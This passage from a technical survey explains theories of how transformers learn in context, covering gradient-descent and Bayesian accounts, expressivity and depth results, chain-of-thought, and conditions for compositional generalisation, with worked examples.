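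Their formula also predicts which changes between training and testing the trained layer can handle. A w far from those in training causes no difficulty, because the weights do not store a particular w. This may help to explain how Goddard and colleagues' transformers could solve regression tasks far outside their training range, though those networks were deeper and the theorem does not cover them. The weights do store Λ, however, so the layer fails when the scale of the inputs changes. If the test inputs are twice as large as the training inputs in every direction, the average of the products yᵢxᵢ grows fourfold while the preconditioner stays the same, so the predictions are about four times too large.

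Zhang and colleagues found that a single linear layer still failed on such shifts even when the spread of the inputs varied across its training prompts. Larger transformers with softmax attention performed better, especially when trained this way.

The layer's error also has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of examples in the test prompt, and the other in proportion to 1/N², where N is the number in each training prompt. Adding examples to the test prompt reduces only the first part, so some error remains unless the training prompts were long as well.

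The proofs cover less for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues showed that with certain weights fixed at zero, a network of L linear attention layers performs L steps of preconditioned gradient descent. They also showed that some of these settings are critical points, where the gradient of the training error is zero. A critical point need not be the best solution, but in their three-layer experiments the error at these points was close to zero.

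Other theorists have extended the list of methods that attention can carry out. Bai and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers can implement the Lasso, a regression method for cases where most entries of w are zero. They also showed that transformers can choose between algorithms in context, according to *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026), which extends the approach to reinforcement learning, where a learner improves its choices using rewards. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends it to predicting which of two classes an input belongs to.

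### The comparison with real language models

Von Oswald and colleagues' formal hypothesis covers in-context learning by transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence, which would include language models, though they expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the evidence shows that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a given task, but not that a language model trained on ordinary text learns from its prompt in this way.

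One reason is that researchers train and test the regression networks on exactly the same kind of problem, always written as a series of x and y pairs. Language models train mostly on text that isn't arranged this way. *Learning without training* (2025) similarly notes that research linking in-context learning to gradient descent in standard transformers has largely used prompts made of input–output pairs.

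Shen and colleagues also compared the hand-built weights with those of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In a model that size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed query and key matrices would be zero, but LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is a weak objection because the construction fixes only the product of the query and key matrices, as von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out. Many pairs of dense matrices have the same sparse product.

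Their point about the factor η/N is harder to dismiss. The hand-built weights include the division by N, so weights set for two examples give the wrong result for four. In the earlier case, repeating each study example would raise the first layer's prediction from 2.5 to 5. Language models have to handle prompts with any number of examples. A softmax might make the needed adjustment, because it divides by a total that grows with the number of positions, but the linear construction has no such mechanism.

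Shen and colleagues next argue that in-context learning depends more on the order of the examples than gradient descent does. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order can't affect the result. When they put eight examples of a news-classification task into LLaMA's prompt in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied much more than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples in different orders. The variation was also larger than with versions of gradient descent that process the examples a few at a time.

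They add that a model in which each position draws only on earlier ones will obviously be sensitive to order. That claim is too strong, since Garg and colleagues' transformer had the same restriction and closely matched least squares, which ignores the order of the examples. The LLaMA experiment is still good evidence that the model's in-context learning is not batch gradient descent.

Finally, Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning. On four classification datasets, they gave LLaMA between one and eight examples of a task in its prompt, then separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. In-context learning was generally more accurate, and the two methods favoured different words in the output. Fine-tuning needed many more examples to do well. On the news task, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512. The results were similar when they fine-tuned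 only the value matrix of one layer, where the constructions suggested the small model might be.

This is strong evidence against a claim by Dai and colleagues (2023) that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the model. It is weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis, in which the small model can exist entirely in the network's activations, because fine-tuning LLaMA's own matrices is different from fitting a linear model to features that LLaMA computes. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not try every part of the network and conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

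### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

An older theory describes what a well-trained model should predict but not how it computes the prediction. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a document usually follows one hidden pattern, which the paper calls a concept. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out which concept the document follows.

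Now suppose a prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. The model can treat the prompt as another document, infer that the concept is "name, then nationality", and answer "Polish". In general, the probability of an output is

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

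The model averages its predictions under every concept, weighting each by the concept's probability given the prompt. Suppose there are only two concepts, equally likely at first, and that "German" follows Einstein's name with probability 0.5 under the nationality concept and 0.01 under the occupation concept. After that example, the probability of the nationality concept is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01), or about 98%. After a second, equally informative example, its probability is about 99.96%, and the occupation concept hardly affects the answer.

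Raventós and colleagues' memorising predictor has the same form, with training tasks in place of concepts. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer when the tasks come from a normal distribution, so Akyürek and colleagues' finding that transformers choose the ideal penalty also supports the Bayesian theory. For regression, the two theories are compatible, since gradient descent and matrix updates can compute or approximate the answer that Bayes' rule specifies. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) combines the theories, using Bayes' rule to define the target of pretraining and the algorithms to study how a network learns to reach it.

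The theory is harder to prove because prompts differ from training documents. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" as a prompt does, so the prompt is improbable under every concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still converges on the right concept as the number of examples grows, provided that each example contains enough evidence to outweigh the misleading signal from the jumps. Longer examples contain more evidence. The proof assumes that a hidden Markov model (a chain of hidden states, each of which produces a word) generates the documents, that the language model has learned their distribution perfectly, and that the concept behind the prompt occurred in training.

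The researchers tested these ideas on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Transformers learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, and when they kept every possible pair of neighbouring words but removed the consistent patterns. It also failed when the prompts used five new concepts.

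The theory does not explain all of the results. In one setting, transformers with 12 and 16 layers predicted the training distribution equally well, but scored 81% and 85% in context. Xie and colleagues note that their analysis, which considers only the training distribution, does not cover this effect of size. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, scored 96% with far fewer parameters, possibly because its design resembles the process that generated the text. But Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks never learned in context from drawings of characters. A network's ability to approximate Bayes' rule therefore depends on how well its design suits the data.

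Bayesian learning can also be tested directly. Suppose a Bayesian learner sees observations whose order carries no information, such as flips of a possibly biased coin, and gives heads a probability of 70%. If one draws the next flip from this prediction and adds it to the record, the learner's probability of heads on the following flip may rise or fall, but on average it must still be 70%. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a study from the same year in which large language models violated this property, and whose researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

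Networks trained on a known family of problems come much closer. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments by Reuter and colleagues, who trained transformers on several statistical models and compared them with slow but accurate Bayesian calculations. The transformers often matched or approached the Bayesian results, and often stayed close when the test data differed from the training data. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites an earlier finding that capable transformers follow Bayesian predictors on the families of functions they trained on but depart from them on others. The paper's own test is stricter than comparing average error, because it calculates the exact Bayesian prediction after every token and checks whether this also predicts how a transformer responds to controlled changes in its input.

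### Regression and discrete rules

In these regression theories, each prediction is a weighted sum of the answers in the examples, even after many gradient steps or when the network first turns the inputs into features. This suits tasks where the network must infer a hidden list of numbers, but it causes trouble in the invented language where "wib" is RED, "tol" is BLUE and "wib zup" is RED RED. There, "tol zup" should be BLUE BLUE, but no study example has BLUE in the second place. If the network treats each place in the output separately, no weighted sum of the examples' answers can put BLUE there.

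A network could avoid the problem by using features under which the second place of "tol zup" resembles the first place of "tol". Those features would already have to reflect that "zup" doubles, which the examples are supposed to teach. Tang and colleagues' circuit gets the right answer on a similar task differently, by filling a pattern of positions with new colours. The theory of gradient descent in attention covers how a network fits a model once the examples are in a suitable form, but not how it finds that form.

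Garg and colleagues tested one kind of discrete rule, decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. After about 100 examples from a new tree with four levels of tests, their transformer could predict the tree's answers, while two standard algorithms for learning trees did much worse. This is impressive, but it only measures behaviour, and the proofs about linear attention do not explain how the network learns the trees.

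Bayesian theory can in principle handle discrete rules, since a concept can be an interpretation grammar. But the failure of a transformer trained with MLC on f g f casts doubt on how well the theory describes such networks. The study examples allowed only one answer, so an exact Bayesian learner with the training generator as its prior would always answer f g f correctly, while the transformer never did. Training reduces the average error, and queries like f g f are rare, so a network can be close to Bayes' rule on average and still be completely wrong about a particular arrangement.

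The Bayesian account also makes systematicity depend on which concepts the learner considers possible. If it considers only the combinations that occurred in training, no number of examples will lead it to a new one, as happened with Xie and colleagues' five new concepts. They suggest that a model could reach some unseen concepts if it learned to separate meaning from syntax, for instance through general operations such as copying and reordering that apply to any content, but they did not test this. MLC trains a network on such operations, but the network applied new rules reliably only when they had the same form as those in training.

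## Which compositions a transformer can represent and which it learns

Theorists have proved that one transformer with fixed weights can run programs supplied in its prompt, including programs built from smaller ones. These proofs show only that suitable weights exist. Training might never produce them, and the same design might equally well allow unsystematic weights. The proofs therefore don't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who accepted from the start that a network can implement a symbol system and whose argument is about whether the design guarantees systematicity.

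### Prompts that work as programs

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation*, constructed a transformer whose prompt specifies what to compute, much as a program does for a computer. They proved that, with these particular weights, if the transformer can run the "subprograms" separately, it can also run their combination. For example, if one prompt encodes doubling a sequence and another encodes reversing it, the transformer can double and then reverse when it receives both. An earlier version, *Universality, Composition Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation All In-Context*, describes the joining as simple concatenation. The theorem has one form for a single pass through the network and another for several passes.

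Chen (2026), in *DeepThink*, summarises the conditions. The functions must be Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input, and the inputs must come from a bounded range. Rules about words easily meet both conditions if sequence length is limited. A more restrictive condition is that one has to choose the family of functions, the accuracy and the maximum chain length before constructing the transformer.

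A standard calculation shows why the length matters. Suppose each function can magnify an existing error by a factor of up to Λ, and the transformer adds a new error of at most ε at every step. After K steps, the total error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1+\Lambda+\Lambda^2+\dots+\Lambda^{K-1})$$

If Λ is 2, this comes to 1,023ε after ten steps and over a million times ε after twenty. A transformer accurate enough for ten functions may therefore be useless for twenty. The theorem gives systematicity up to a chosen length, but not unlimited productivity.

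The theorem also assumes a prompt that already encodes the right program. In the invented language where "wib zup" means RED RED, it covers applying a doubling rule but not inferring from the example that "zup" doubles. *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, a companion paper by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), partly closes this gap for regression. It shows that a single softmax head can compute functions of the residual w·x − y to any accuracy. Gradient descent needs this residual, so the prompt can supply the data and parameters for a learning algorithm.

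Some of these proofs use soft prompts, which are lists of arbitrary numbers in place of words, but real prompts are restricted to tokens from a finite vocabulary. *Vocabulary In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Ma, Xu and Cai, 2025) proves that with such prompts, a single-layer transformer without position information cannot approximate every continuous function, however long the prompt, but that position information can make this possible.

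### Universality without training

*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) proves that a single transformer can exactly reproduce any attention-only transformer with the same number of layers and heads when only its embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, is changed. The embedding acts as a description of the transformer to imitate, like the program on the tape of a universal Turing machine.

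This takes very long vectors. To imitate a transformer with H heads (at least two), L layers, vectors of length D and d numbers per head, it is enough for the vectors to have length

$$\frac{2H(H^L-1)}{H-1}\,d+H^L D$$

With eight heads, three layers, D = 128 and d = 16, the length is 84,224. Liu and colleagues also proved that exponential growth with the number of layers is unavoidable for any method that copies the original's attention patterns.

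Drawing the fixed weights at random still gives a universal transformer with probability 1. In experiments on balancing parentheses and following chains of look-ups, training only the embedding gave perfect or near-perfect accuracy. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves a related result for prompts, using a one-layer transformer with random weights. It responds to the usual weakness of such theorems, that they depend on particular weights which training may never find.

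These results make expressive power poor evidence of systematicity. A random network that can imitate every transformer of a given size can also imitate unsystematic ones, such as one that handles "John loves Mary" correctly but fails on "Mary loves John". The embedding or the prompt determines which transformer it imitates.

### How many layers a chain needs

A transformer with a fixed number of layers is also limited in how many steps it can compute in sequence, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Some long calculations don't need many sequential steps. For example, a network can combine a list of numbers into a sum all at once because the order doesn't matter. A chain of arbitrary functions is harder, because each function takes the previous one's output as its input.

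Suppose the prompt gives four functions as look-up tables, with one token for each entry, and asks for f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(A)))). The relevant entries are f₁(A) = C, f₂(C) = B, f₃(B) = D and f₄(D) = A. In the first layer, the last position can find the entry for f₁(A) and copy C. It cannot also look up f₂(C) in that layer, because it computes the layer's queries before it has C. It can get B in the second layer, D in the third and A in the fourth.

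Ramesh and colleagues proved that weights of this kind exist for functions stored in the network. Their construction uses three layers for a chain of three functions, each applying the next function. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) reach a similar layer count for an agent that acts, receives feedback and updates its state over a series of turns. The depth of their construction grows at most in proportion to the number of turns.

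A network can use fewer layers by combining the tables before it has computed which entries it needs. In the first layer, the entry f₁(A) = C can look up f₂(C) = B, which gives an entry in a combined table that maps A directly to B. The same layer can combine f₃ and f₄. The second layer joins the two combined tables, and the third looks up A in the result. Doubling the length of the chain then requires only one more layer, but a long enough chain still exceeds any fixed depth. The general argument that no other arrangement avoids this growth relies on a standard assumption in complexity theory about what circuits of fixed depth can compute.

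### What written steps change

A model that writes out its intermediate results needs more passes instead of more layers. It writes C, reads C back as part of its input, writes B, and so on. A single attention layer can do each look-up if the position indicates which function comes next.

| Functions in the chain | Layers, one function per layer | Layers, combining tables in pairs | Written results with a single layer |
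|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 5 | 16 |
| 64 | 64 | 7 | 64 |

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that one layer cannot get by with a fixed number of written steps. If the functions act on n items, and the layer has H heads, vectors of length d and p bits for each number, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{Hdp}}$$

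The proof compares the layer to two people who hold different functions and must follow the chain by sending each other messages. If the layer could solve the problem in R written steps, the two people could solve a slightly shorter chain in 2R rounds, exchanging 2RH(d+1)p bits in total. Following a long chain in few rounds takes far more communication than that.

The bound matters only for very large problems. With eight heads, vectors of length 64 and 16-bit numbers, Hdp is 8,192. The proof uses a chain of √(n/Hdp)/100 functions, so a chain of ten requires about 8 billion items. The theorem therefore shows that the number of steps must grow, but not how many steps a real model needs on an ordinary problem.

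Written steps also help a model learn from the examples in its prompt. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) tested whether transformers could apply two functions in a row after seeing only inputs and final answers. This was hardest when the two functions had never appeared together in training. The larger models could do the task when the examples also included the intermediate result, whether before or after the answer. An intermediate result that comes after the answer can't help the model compute that answer, so part of the benefit must come from the extra information in the examples.

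Putting the intermediate step before the answer worked better, even for the smallest model and with short prompts. It also worked for chains of three and four functions, which no model could answer in one step. *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought* (2023) analyses this as a process in which the model first filters the examples for the parts that belong to the current step, then learns that step in context as if it were a separate task.

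Limited depth might be part of why MLC's transformer fails on f g f, since the network writes its answer without intermediate results. Its success on f f f doesn't rule this out, because applying f three times reverses all the words, which doesn't require dependent steps. But the network did well on some other queries that mix f and g in three applications, so depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

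### When training finds the weights

Ramesh and colleagues' construction extends naturally to five functions in five layers, but their trained networks did not learn to compose five functions in a single pass. Similarly, Kobayashi and colleagues' plain transformer did not learn a solution that it could represent.

Training sometimes finds a known solution. Yin and Wang, whose transformers joined fragments of a chain of letters, also wrote a program that solves the task by copying the order from the example and applying stored rules. They proved that this program has the lowest possible error on both the training fragments and the full test chains. Training on fragments therefore favoured a method that also works on full chains, and they report that transformers learned the same structure. In general, the best method for the training data may not be the best for the test.

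The training objective also affects which algorithm a transformer learns. When Wu and colleagues trained transformers to imitate the decisions of a known algorithm, the networks learned to carry out all three algorithms they tried. When they trained on rewards instead, different rewards led to different decision rules. The existence theorem is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to predict which rule a network will learn.

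*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language and a compiler that turns its programs, including those with loops, into transformer weights without training. Compiling an algorithm is a practical way to show that a transformer can represent it, without depending on whether a transformer would learn it.

### Attention scores as a code for operations

Expressive power alone does not explain why transformers sometimes do learn to recombine what they know. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, propose an explanation based on having several attention heads. A hypernetwork is a network that produces the weights of another network. They show that an attention layer is one, by rearranging the usual formula for its output at position q:

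$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}W^{\text{out}}_h\sum_k a_{h,q,k}\,W^{\text{value}}_h x_k=\sum_k\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_{h,q,k}\,W^{\text{out}}_h W^{\text{value}}_h\Big)x_k$$

Here x_k is the vector at position k, and a_{h,q,k} is the weight that head h gives to position k when it computes the output at q. The two W matrices belong to head h. The right side regroups the left side's head-by-head sum by position. The part in brackets is a single matrix that acts on x_k, and the H attention weights for positions q and k determine how much each head contributes to it. Schug and colleagues call these H numbers a latent code.

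Suppose x_k is the number 3 and there are two heads. The first head's matrices double a number and the second head's change its sign. The code (1, 0) gives 6, the code (0, 1) gives −3, and the code (0.5, 0.5) gives 1.5. The code selects or mixes operations, much as the task code z mixed the modules in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments. Every pair of positions uses the same matrices, which encourages the network to learn reusable ones.

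The first experiment used fuzzy logic, where "and" is the smaller of two numbers, "or" is the larger, and "not x" is 1 − x. Each function joins several terms with "or", and each term joins all the inputs, any of which may be negated, with "and". One example is (x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (not x₁ and x₂ and not x₃ and x₄). With inputs 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the terms are 0.2 and 0.7, so the answer is 0.7.

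The transformers had to infer the function from examples in the input. Given enough examples, they could handle new combinations of familiar terms, though they did worse as the researchers held more combinations out of training. None could solve functions made of terms that had never occurred in training.

The second experiment used a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a 3×3 grid of patterns. Each panel consisted of four whole numbers from 0 to 7, and the network had to predict the ninth panel from the other eight. For each of the four numbers, a hidden rule determined its value in the third panel of a row from its values in the first two. If the rule was addition modulo 8, for example, 5 and 6 gave 3. The order of the numbers could differ between columns, so the network also had to identify which numbers corresponded.

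Schug and colleagues held out a quarter of the combinations of rules from training. Transformers that were large enough and trained on enough data solved about 80% of the problems built from these combinations. A simple classifier, trained on the network's internal codes for familiar combinations, could identify which rule the network was applying in the held-out ones, especially from the codes in later layers. Addition and subtraction had very similar codes, which suggests that the network reused one operation for both.

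Decoding information from a network is only weak evidence that the network uses it, so the experiments that changed the network are more informative. With one head, a layer has a single matrix that it can only rescale, and accuracy on new combinations dropped noticeably when the number of heads was reduced to one. But a single head also limits each layer to one attention pattern, which could itself lower accuracy.

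*Attention as a Hypernetwork* also introduces HYLA, a variant that makes the generated operation nonlinear and normalises the attention weights across heads. HYLA did better on new combinations, particularly with small networks and little data. This supports the paper's account of how attention can encourage reuse, because the changes were designed to strengthen the proposed mechanism. The mechanism doesn't guarantee reuse, however, since training determines what each head's matrices do.

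### A condition that guarantees generalisation

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, asks when correct answers on the training data guarantee correct answers on new combinations. The analysis treats a model as a series of components, each of which turns some input values into one output value. The condition has three parts:

1. The model's steps match those of a correct way to break down the task (structural alignment).
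2. On the training data, no internal value stands for two different intermediate results (an unambiguous representation).
3. On the training data, no two internal values stand for the same intermediate result (a minimised representation).

To state this formally, let H be the model's computations and Z a correct breakdown of the task. Z must give the right answer for every example, and any input that one of its components receives in the test must also occur in training. For each component c that computes an intermediate result, ξ_c is the set of pairs (u, v) in which the model's value is u and the corresponding value in Z is v on some training example. The model meets the condition if there is a Z such that

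$$H\cong_S Z\quad\text{and, for every }c,\ \ \xi_c\text{ is a function with }|\text{domain}(\xi_c)|=|\text{image}(\xi_c)|$$

The symbol ≅_S means that the two have the same steps, connected in the same way. The second part means that the model's intermediate values correspond one to one with the correct ones. In a new combination, each component then receives inputs that occurred in training and gives the same outputs as before. This holds at every step, so the answer is correct. Li checked the proof with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

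Li's example task is to compute y = (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃, where ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

| Inputs x₁x₂x₃ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | Answer y | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | training |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | training |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | training |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | training |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | training |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | training |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | test |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | test |

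The aligned network first computes a hidden value h from x₁ and x₂, then combines h with x₃. If h takes only two values in training, "10" and "01" must share one, because they lead to the same answers when x₃ is 1. The training data include "01" with x₃ = 0, so the network can also give the correct answer for the input 100. If h had a separate value for "10", the second step would receive a combination of h and x₃ that did not occur in training.

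The rule "y equals x₂" fits the first four training examples but gets both test cases wrong, so the last two examples are needed to rule it out. The full method adds noise and a penalty to keep h simple, and it got every test case right in all 25 runs. Removing the aligned structure, the last two training examples or the pressure for simplicity reduced test accuracy to zero.

Chang and colleagues' transformer eventually did well on new combinations while still representing the same hidden token in several different ways, which breaks the third part of the condition. This is compatible with the theorem, under which the condition is necessary only for guaranteed success. The proof assumes that a model can provably generalise only if every component's test inputs, or something equivalent, occurred in training. Given this assumption, the model's own computation counts as a correct breakdown and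 is trivially aligned with itself. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a network must copy the grammar an experimenter had in mind.

The sufficient condition is more useful in practice, but its guarantee depends on knowing the structure of the task, which Li regards as indispensable knowledge. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection therefore still stands, because the designer has to supply the structure. Li adds that a single program, such as a general parser, can serve as the structure for every input, so the designer doesn't have to specify a separate one for each sentence. A transformer that interprets programs in its prompt, like the one Hu, Chen and colleagues constructed, might provide such a structure, but the attention formula doesn't ensure that training will produce one.
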